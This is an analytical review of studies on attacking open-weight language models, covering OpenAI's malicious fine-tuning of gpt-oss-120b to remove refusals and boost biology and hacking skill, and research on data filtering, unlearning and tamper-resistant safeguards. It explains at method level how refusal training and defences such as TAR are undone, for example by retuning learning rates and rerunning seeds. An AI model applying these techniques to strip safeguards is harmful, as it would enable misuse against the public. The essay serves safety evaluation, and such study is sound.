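*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights, using a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. The assumed attacker knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect expert data on a dangerous subject, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch.

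The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the top of the budget range. If an hour on an H100 processor costs $2, then $1 million buys about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours that pre-training gpt-oss-120b took, but $9 million buys more than twice the full amount. With $9 million, a lack of expertise and data and the cost of failed attempts must be the main obstacles to the attacker training their own model.

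OpenAI used its most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning, which outsiders don't have, so the test probably went beyond the imagined attacker's skill and software. METR (2025) points out in an account of its outside review that the test didn't cover richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from the improved model without paying for the improvement, so the budget behind an attack can be much bigger than the attacker's own.

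### What the training changed in biology

The first kind of training removed refusals. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general benchmarks held up, whereas most of the models' scores in AISI's auditing exercise fell after anti-refusal training. The second kind of training aimed to improve skill in one field. OpenAI trained one version of the model on biology problems, with a web browser to use, and another on hacking exercises.

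Wallace and colleagues used four main tests to compare the biology version with human experts and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Lower |
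| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down (multiple choice) | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The expert scores aren't all calculated the same way. The 80% comes from experts voting on each answer, while the 36.4% is the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile. On the multiple-choice test, an expert at that percentile scores only 63%, which every model exceeded. The one-point lead over o3 is also fragile, since o3 scored highest on that test too in OpenAI's model card, which used the released version of gpt-oss.

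Scores changed most on the long written answers, where the released model got zero because it always refused and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. By their account, the attack mainly elicited knowledge the model already had and let it look up more, and taught it relatively little.

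SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser. In its wider assessment, which included manual tests, SecureBio still rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

### Hacking exercises and the number of tries

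In the hacking exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and left it about three points below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

The training had little to unlock, because the original model never refused these tasks and a browser didn't help much. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to computer security, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Supervised fine-tuning and other ways of choosing the next action added at most four percentage points.

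The number of tries is part of the budget as well. Wallace and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve tries succeeded, and fitted a formula to estimate the effect of more tries:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, with N = *k*ᵅ.

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single try, *k* is the number of tries, and α reflects how much the tries resemble each other. If the tries are independent, α is 1 and N equals *k*. With *p* = 5%, twelve independent tries would solve 46% of the challenges. If α were one half, twelve tries would count as about 3.5 independent ones and would solve 16%, because a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way.

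The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 tries. Someone searching public software for flaws on their own machines might be able to make that many. On a live system, each failed try could alert the defenders, so the model is less useful to an attacker who has to stay hidden.

### Consensus voting and halved biology data

Wallace and colleagues also tried consensus voting, in which several copies of the model answer a question independently and the most common answer is used. It didn't raise the score on the multiple-choice biology test. Voting corrects occasional slips, but not mistakes the model makes consistently. If the model chooses the right option 30% of the time and the same wrong one 50% of the time, a vote among many copies will almost always pick the wrong one. This result doesn't show whether more compute would help with tasks the model can work on in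 steps.

A second null result concerns the removal of biology text from the training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources before pre-training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose training text had not been cut this way. They gave both models the same anti-refusal training, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

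They suggest that an attacker may not quickly gain much by pre-training gpt-oss on more biology. The evidence is weak because the two models may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores, and half of a large collection may still contain most of the facts. OpenAI had also separately filtered out hazardous biological material. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting those documents back might improve the model more than reinforcement learning did. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about more thorough filtering of the training text.

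### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI used the results to answer two questions. The first was how much harm someone could do with the model, or its absolute risk. Under OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level. Since fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below "High" in both biology and hacking.

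The second question was marginal risk, or how much the release would add to what people could already do with other models. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most tests at least one of the other three came close. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss already led. They called the added risk small and said the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

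Marginal risk depends on when the developer measures it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. When SecureBio tested gpt-oss, DeepSeek's model was the strongest available rival, and fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. If the two newer models had come out a little later, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance.

Small increases can also add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model two points better than the best one available, the best public score rises by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk. They expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

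### How well the comparisons hold up

The comparison with rival open models was uneven because OpenAI trained only its own model for misuse. Wallace and colleagues argue that most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that beats it is probably more capable. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on a DeepSeek model, to estimate how much browsing would help a rival.

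Their reply is right about one of two possible errors. Suppose fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50% and a rival that hasn't been fine-tuned scores 48%, so gpt-oss appears to be two points ahead. If the same training would raise the rival to 58% and no attack could get gpt-oss above 52%, the comparison overstates the advance, because gpt-oss is actually six points behind. But if a better attack would bring gpt-oss to 60% and the rival could reach only 51%, the comparison understates the advance, which is really nine points. Leaving the rival without fine-tuning therefore makes the estimate cautious only if OpenAI's attack came close to the best possible one.

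The model card is inconsistent on that point. It says the biology tests aim for upper-bound capabilities, but that the scores on the hacking exercises are likely lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues also list possible shortcomings in their work, including small training sets and simple tools. They expected no dramatic gains from more reinforcement learning, since the model had already had so much of it. That argument is reasonable for more of the same training, but it doesn't cover methods invented after the release, like the scaffold that later raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows.

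The argument about absolute risk has a different weakness. According to METR, o3 was itself close to the High level in biology. It had beaten the expert score on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA, and OpenAI had already treated a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High. A model somewhat worse than o3 may therefore be only slightly below High, and much of the argument relies on tests of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols.

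### Outside review of the gpt-oss test

OpenAI designed and ran the attack, set the thresholds and interpreted the results, but it invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers read a draft and non-public details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. The changes included a new test based on unpublished protocols, more training on finding errors, and clearer reporting of refusals.

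OpenAI turned down a proposal to use stronger scaffolding in every test because it expected limited gains. Another reviewer proposed dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave a safety signal that the other tests didn't.

METR submitted 17 of the recommendations and counts eight as implemented, although it says OpenAI counted nine. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model as a whole or the decision to release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval for its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

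METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check much of the method, but not whether a given score should have stopped the release.

### Tests of later open models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should always test a model under adversarial fine-tuning before releasing its weights. It adds that they should also consider other changes users could make, such as compressing the model or merging it with another.

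A limited search of research papers found no comparable test of a 2026 open-weight model by its developer or a government institute. The search didn't cover the companies' and institutes' own websites, so such tests may exist. The gpt-oss study compared models from the summer of 2025, so its finding of a small marginal risk may not hold for stronger models.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice is more demanding than most voluntary commitments, though companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

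The safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering, better tools and more computing at test time. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and test the model with the kind of tools it is likely to have in use.

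The code doesn't set an attack budget. Each company writes its own risk scenarios, which determine the relevant misusers. A company whose scenarios include only amateurs could comply with a much weaker attack than OpenAI's. The code partly compensates by requiring a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and why they consider the risks acceptable.

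Its main standard is absolute, since companies normally have to define risk levels by what a model can do. The security rules use marginal reasoning, exempting companies from having to protect a model against theft if a more capable one can already be downloaded.

### What outside evaluators can try

Outside evaluators can freely attack an open-weight model once it is public, but before release they depend on the access the company grants.

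An evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished product may be testing its filters as much as the model. Some companies provide a "helpful-only" version, which they haven't trained to refuse. Testing this version saves the evaluator from having to train away refusals, but it doesn't show what further training in biology or hacking could add.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines grey-box access to include fine-tuning, but choosing a different training objective requires white-box access. An evaluator with only grey-box access might therefore be unable to repeat OpenAI's reinforcement learning. Companies have reasons to be careful, because an evaluator could leak training data that removes safeguards or use a model without refusals to do harm. The paper suggests letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or at the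 company's offices, so that the weights never leave the company's servers.

Time is another limit. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to try known prompts and standard tests, but hardly enough to collect expert data, train a model, find out why the training failed and try again.

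The code requires companies to give evaluators adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also requires independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. But even an evaluator with the weights and a month might lack a seven-figure budget and a leading company's training methods. A failed attack by that evaluator would be weak evidence about what an attacker with both could do.

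## When a failed attack shows that knowledge is absent

When an attack doesn't raise a model's score, either the model lacks the knowledge or the attack was too weak to bring it out. An evaluator can tell which is more likely by running the same attack on models in which the knowledge is present but hidden, to see how often the attack works. The evaluator should also run it on at least one control model that never had the knowledge, because the attack itself may teach some of it. The control's gain is an estimate of how much.

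After a failed attack, the odds that the knowledge is absent and not just hidden are

(odds before the attack) × P(failure | absent) / P(failure | hidden).

Suppose that a model is equally likely beforehand to lack the knowledge or to have it hidden, and that the attack fails on 90% of models that lack it. The attack teaches the other 10% enough to look successful. If it fails on only 5% of models with hidden knowledge, a failure raises the probability that the knowledge is absent to about 95%. If it fails on half of those models, the probability rises to only 64%.

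The 5% figure applies to a new model only if that model resembles the ones used to measure it, especially in how it might be hiding the knowledge, because an attack that undoes one hiding method may well fail against another.

Control models are hard to find because most language models were trained on a large part of the web, and nobody knows exactly what their training data left out. Halving the biology text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, isn't enough to produce one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their own.

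### Models that never read the biology

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and filtered out documents about dual-use biology for the others.

To build the filter, another language model extracted specialised terms from about 15,000 relevant papers, and 6,178 remained after checking. A simple program then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The "strong filter" removed all flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. The "weak filter" did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the total computation.

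On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the dual-use documents, though more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filtered models were therefore probably trained on a little of the dual-use material, and have some knowledge of the subject, though very little.

The table gives the scores before any attack. The general score is the average of four tests, one of which is MMLU.

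| Model | WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, fill-in | MMLU | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' general ability little, if at all, and lowered their fill-in scores to about 25%, the level of guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing on that test, so even a successful attack could show only a small effect.

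A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a weakly filtered model and an unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the biology filtered out. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

### The same attacks on hidden and missing knowledge

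The unfiltered model had learned some of the biology, so the researchers could use circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on a subject, to make a version in which that knowledge was hidden. With ordinary prompts, this version was hard to tell from a filtered model. It appeared slightly more ignorant on multiple-choice questions and slightly less ignorant on fill-in questions.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because general encyclopedia text teaches very little specialised biology, so whatever the circuit-broken model regained must already have been in its weights.

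They then trained the models on dual-use biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, with two runs of full fine-tuning and two of LoRA. They plot the results as curves without listing the scores. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. The filtered models also resisted the other attacks, except the latent-space attack on multiple-choice questions.

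This result is more impressive because the attack was giving the models some of the answers. The papers included some that the benchmark's creators had used to write the questions, and the models still learned slowly.

The result also helps interpret the scores of the unlearned Llama models, which jumped from about 26% to 66% after at most a few dozen steps of training on biology papers. It was unclear how much of that gain was new learning from the papers. If the filtered models learned only part of what the unfiltered model knew after thousands of steps on such papers, the Llama models probably learned very little in a few dozen, and most of the 66% was hidden knowledge. The comparison isn't exact, since Llama-3-8B is more capable and may learn faster from the same text.

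A rise of a few points under attack may not be evidence of any knowledge. In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and trained filtered models on the result, hoping to make the models more resistant. In many cases their biology scores went up instead. False papers can't have taught the models the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made them better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

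Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms, as they admit. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable data. The data may be the bigger obstacle, because building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

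Other researchers can reuse these models as controls. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* describes 18 public models, one unfiltered and 17 with filtering or other safeguards. Someone with a new attack can check that it succeeds on the circuit-broken version of the unfiltered model, and measure how much knowledge it adds to the filtered ones.

### Why quick relearning suggests suppression

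Two models can behave identically and still differ in what their weights contain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with 100-million-parameter models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

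When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random initial weights to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three gave nearly the same answers before this fine-tuning, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights. They got the same result with arithmetic, using multiplication and division as the forgotten skills.

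If unlearning only blocks access to knowledge that is still in the model, further training just has to remove the block. A model that never learned the facts has to learn each one from text that states or implies it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with unlearning in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. When they removed articles on biology and related subjects before training, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered one. When they instead used RMU to unlearn biology after training, it needed 13 million. The articles labelled as biology contained about 137 million tokens, so the filtered model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, which looks very much like learning the subject from the beginning.

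### Removing knowledge without perfect filtering

Filtering requires a developer to label an enormous amount of text, and some relevant documents will get through. Shilov and colleagues tried to handle these by confining the knowledge to a small part of the network. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's second part. Articles labelled as biology could update only these reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training.

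Unlabelled documents on the unwanted subject also tend to update the reserved weights, because the model already processes the subject there. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the rest of a 64-million-weight network learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about one million.

The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model. But it was also slightly worse at other subjects, which might have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a model trained on data from which they had removed only the biology articles. They stopped training that model early so that both were equally good at other subjects. The two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

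Lee and colleagues' experiment with the oracle suggests another method, unlearning the subject and then training a new model, with random initial weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model can learn only from the unlearned model's outputs. This form of distillation made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases nearly as slow as with perfect filtering. They needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training text.

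Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α controls how much of the original survives. Then they trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

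The results were less clear on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. The method made relearning WMDP material harder but lowered MMLU scores by 4.9% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too briefly, with only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original training.

### Slow relearning without ignorance

A developer can also make relearning slower than it would be for a model that simply lacks the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text. At regular intervals during pre-training, they took a step of gradient ascent on some of these documents, which makes the model assign them lower probability.

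The table gives the amount of text on the removed subject that each model needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions on that subject.

| Study | Method | Weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | RMU after training | 254 million | 13 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | Strict filtering | 254 million | 92 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved weights set to zero | 254 million | 92 million |
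| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering, then RMU | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering single tokens | 1.03 billion | 0.23 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering with suppression during training | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million |

The model with suppression needed 20 times as much text to catch up as the one with filtering alone. Its worse starting point in medicine can't be the main reason, because the model that went through RMU started out even worse and caught up 14 times faster than the model with suppression. Training against the medical text must have made medicine harder for the network to learn.

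Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge than quick relearning is that the knowledge was suppressed. Inferring a lack of knowledge is fairly safe for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, because they built the models themselves and did nothing besides filtering to make relearning difficult. An outside evaluator who sees equally slow relearning in a model of unknown history can't rule out that its developer trained it to resist fine-tuning.

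The two studies in the table also differ by a factor of 900 on filtering, probably because they used different kinds of text to judge when a filtered model had caught up with an unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles, and their unfiltered model had trained on many such articles. Glarou and Jaggi pre-trained on web pages and tested on medical research papers. Their unfiltered model had little practice with such papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how the papers are written. The number of tokens a filtered model needs to catch up therefore means little unless the evaluator knows what the model had to learn.

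### Whether the pattern holds for larger models

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. On the stricter version, it scored 43%, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. All of these models are very small by 2026 standards. A much larger one might work out the missing facts from general biology, or learn them from the few documents a filter missed.

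The trends within the small range of model sizes tested are encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text token by token from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in size. They found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest model, they report a 7,000-fold slowdown on the removed subject, measured in computing power. The advantage that Glarou and Jaggi found for suppression over filtering alone also grew, from a factor of 3 at 113 million weights to 20 at a billion. Neither trend is strong evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

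### Missing facts and missing abilities

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and apply it.

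Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this and made them more resistant to prompts with worked examples and latent-space attacks. But no tested model, with any combination of defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

They point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. This is a good reply when one passage contains the whole answer. It is less reassuring when the useful information is spread over many documents and the hard part is putting it together, because filtering out one subject leaves that ability mostly intact.

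The difference probably comes from how models acquire facts and abilities. A specialised fact appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. But models learn abilities such as planning an experiment or explaining a method from text on almost every subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a case in between. It studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with certain protein families left out. Fine-tuning on those families restored performance almost entirely, though larger models needed more compute. What the models had learned from other proteins may have made the missing families easier to learn.

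Filtering seems to have even less effect on a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and complied with harmful requests more often when the prompt contained examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for behaviour that requires only a certain style of response.

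A failed attack on a filtered model is good evidence that the model lacks the facts it would have to recall. To test whether it also lacks the ability to use those facts harmfully, an evaluator has to fine-tune it and give it the relevant documents. That attack succeeded on every model O'Brien and colleagues tried it on.

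## Weak attacks and damaged models

A badly tuned attack can fail to recover knowledge even when the model's weights contain it. A well-tuned attack can also fail if the developer's safeguard has damaged the model so much that it can barely answer any question. Both problems affected tests of a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

### A defence trained against fine-tuning

Most unlearning methods lower a model's score without preparing it for an attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model specifically to do badly after one. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied an unlearning method similar to RMU. Then they repeated a cycle 750 times. In each cycle, a program fine-tuned a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measured how well the copy could predict text on the unwanted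 subject. It then adjusted the original model so that the next attacked copy would do worse. The training minimises

λ₁*L*(attack(θ)) + λ₂*R*(θ),

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. *L* is low when the attacked copy is very uncertain about the unwanted text, and *R* is low when the original model handles other text as it did before. The two λs set the balance.

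The choice of *L* mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, as earlier work had done, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss soon fell again. Rewarding uncertainty seemed to hold the attack back throughout.

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after testing it with 28 attacks. In a revised version of the paper, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps and reported 26 attacks. On average, these attacks raised the TAR model's WMDP-Bio score from 28% to only 35%, while the score of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 31% to 65%. TAR also lowered the model's score on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology from 67% to 55%. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that some LoRA attacks and unfamiliar learning rates (the size of the training steps)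 worked better against TAR than the other attacks.

### What changed the verdict

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the original code to rerun three of the original attacks on the released TAR model, five times each with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). Two of the attacks had reportedly failed, and the third had reached about 45%. The reported scores all fell within the range of the new scores, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%.

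The original figures were therefore plausible results of the attacks, but not the worst ones. If an attack succeeds on 40% of runs, a single run will fail 60% of the time, but five runs will all fail only 8% of the time.

Averaging over attacks also hides successes. If 27 attacks score 30% and one scores 65%, the average is about 31%, but an attacker needs only the one that works. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 original biology attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The original results included a LoRA attack that largely broke the defence.

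Qi and colleagues also looked at why the other attacks failed. They found that the gradients became extremely large in the first few steps, and suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. This resembles the early jump in loss that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to prevent in their design. When Qi and colleagues started with smaller steps and increased them gradually, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the score every time. Attacks were also more reliable with a standard training program than with the original code. The defence seems to have worked mainly by making training unstable, which an experienced attacker would know how to fix.

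Training only on the retain set produced a similar recovery. That data shouldn't have taught the model the suppressed biology, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

An earlier release of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, with scoring by logits. Without any attack, it scored over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and had GPT-4o or people find the answers in the written replies. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results, because always choosing the longest option would score about the same. The later release didn't have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

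Qi and colleagues found the same sensitivity to random seeds in representation noising, the defence that Deeb and Roger overcame after an extensive search over training settings. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder.

### How rankings depend on the attack

*TamperBench*, a benchmark published in February 2026, cites a 2025 review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams find that the best defences last for several hundred. To make such claims comparable, the benchmark runs the same nine attacks on every model and tunes most of the attacks for each model.

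The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They used eight fine-tuning attacks and one attack that perturbed the embeddings. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. They used fixed settings for the embedding attack because each run took seven to eight times as much compute.

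They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. For each pair, they reported the most harmful result among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as vulnerable.

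The limit on MMLU-Pro excludes attacks that ruin the model. Without it, the attack that made Qwen3-8B most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model would agree to almost anything but probably couldn't help much. Damage can therefore make a model look more dangerous on a test of compliance, but it makes the model look safer on a test of knowledge.

How well a defence appeared to work depended heavily on the strength of the attack. In one experiment, the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without this tuning. An evaluator who ran only the weak attack would therefore have thought the defence nearly perfect.

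The effect of chat training also differed between model families. After the attacks, chat-trained versions of Llama 3 gave more harmful answers than versions with only pre-training, but in the Qwen3 family the reverse was true. The two 8-billion-weight Llama models refused equally often, and the chat-trained one scored slightly higher because its answers were more detailed and convincing.

Small models looked resistant for a similar reason. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The small model scored lower mostly because its answers were worse.

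### Measuring during the attack

A single score at the end of an attack doesn't show how quickly a safeguard failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, give the example of two models that end with the same score, although one held out for 400 steps and the other for only 50. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point they calculated

(1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × (average accuracy on three general tests),

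and averaged the result over the attack. They call this average the tamper resistance integral. A model can score well only if it is bad at WMDP-Bio and good at other things at the same time.

The scores didn't always move in one direction, and some models temporarily recovered. The last measurement can therefore be lower than the highest score an attacker could have reached by stopping earlier.

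TAR came last of the eleven. Its average "safety", the first factor, was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing on four-option questions would get 25% right, for a safety of 0.75, and a lack of knowledge wouldn't produce a score that far below guessing. TAR's average general accuracy was also low, at 0.144, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, whatever the subject.

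The integral is less convincing as a way to rank defences. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first, although it has no added defence against tampering. A model that knows little biology to begin with can score well because an attack has little knowledge to recover. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test, too few to separate the Llama model with latent adversarial training (0.321) from an undefended Llama model (0.316). Their main runs used one learning rate. They report stable results with other settings, but the history of TAR is a reason to search more widely.

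### Collapse that looks like resistance

Che and colleagues had found similar damage in their own tests of TAR. The version with the best trade-off scored 28% on WMDP-Bio and only 36% after the best tampering attack, the lowest final score of the eight unlearning methods. But it often struggled to write fluent text, and it scored 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, which grades written answers to open questions. The original model scored 0.78.

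Poor fluency alone can't explain the TAR model's 36%, because the model unlearned with gradient difference did just as badly on MT-Bench, at 0.13, and fine-tuning still raised its WMDP-Bio score to 67%. Qi and colleagues had also raised a released TAR model's score above 60%. Che and colleagues tested that release along with TAR models they had trained themselves, so the 36% may come from a different version than the one Qi and colleagues attacked. Even so, a weak attack is at least as likely to explain the low score as missing knowledge is.

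Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published a clearer case of collapse in September 2026. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and examined how much each one changed the model's response to different texts. For a given set of texts, they computed the average squared gradient of the loss for each weight, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. If *F* is the list of these numbers before unlearning and *F*′ the list afterwards, the relative change is

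‖*F* − *F*′‖ / ‖*F*‖.

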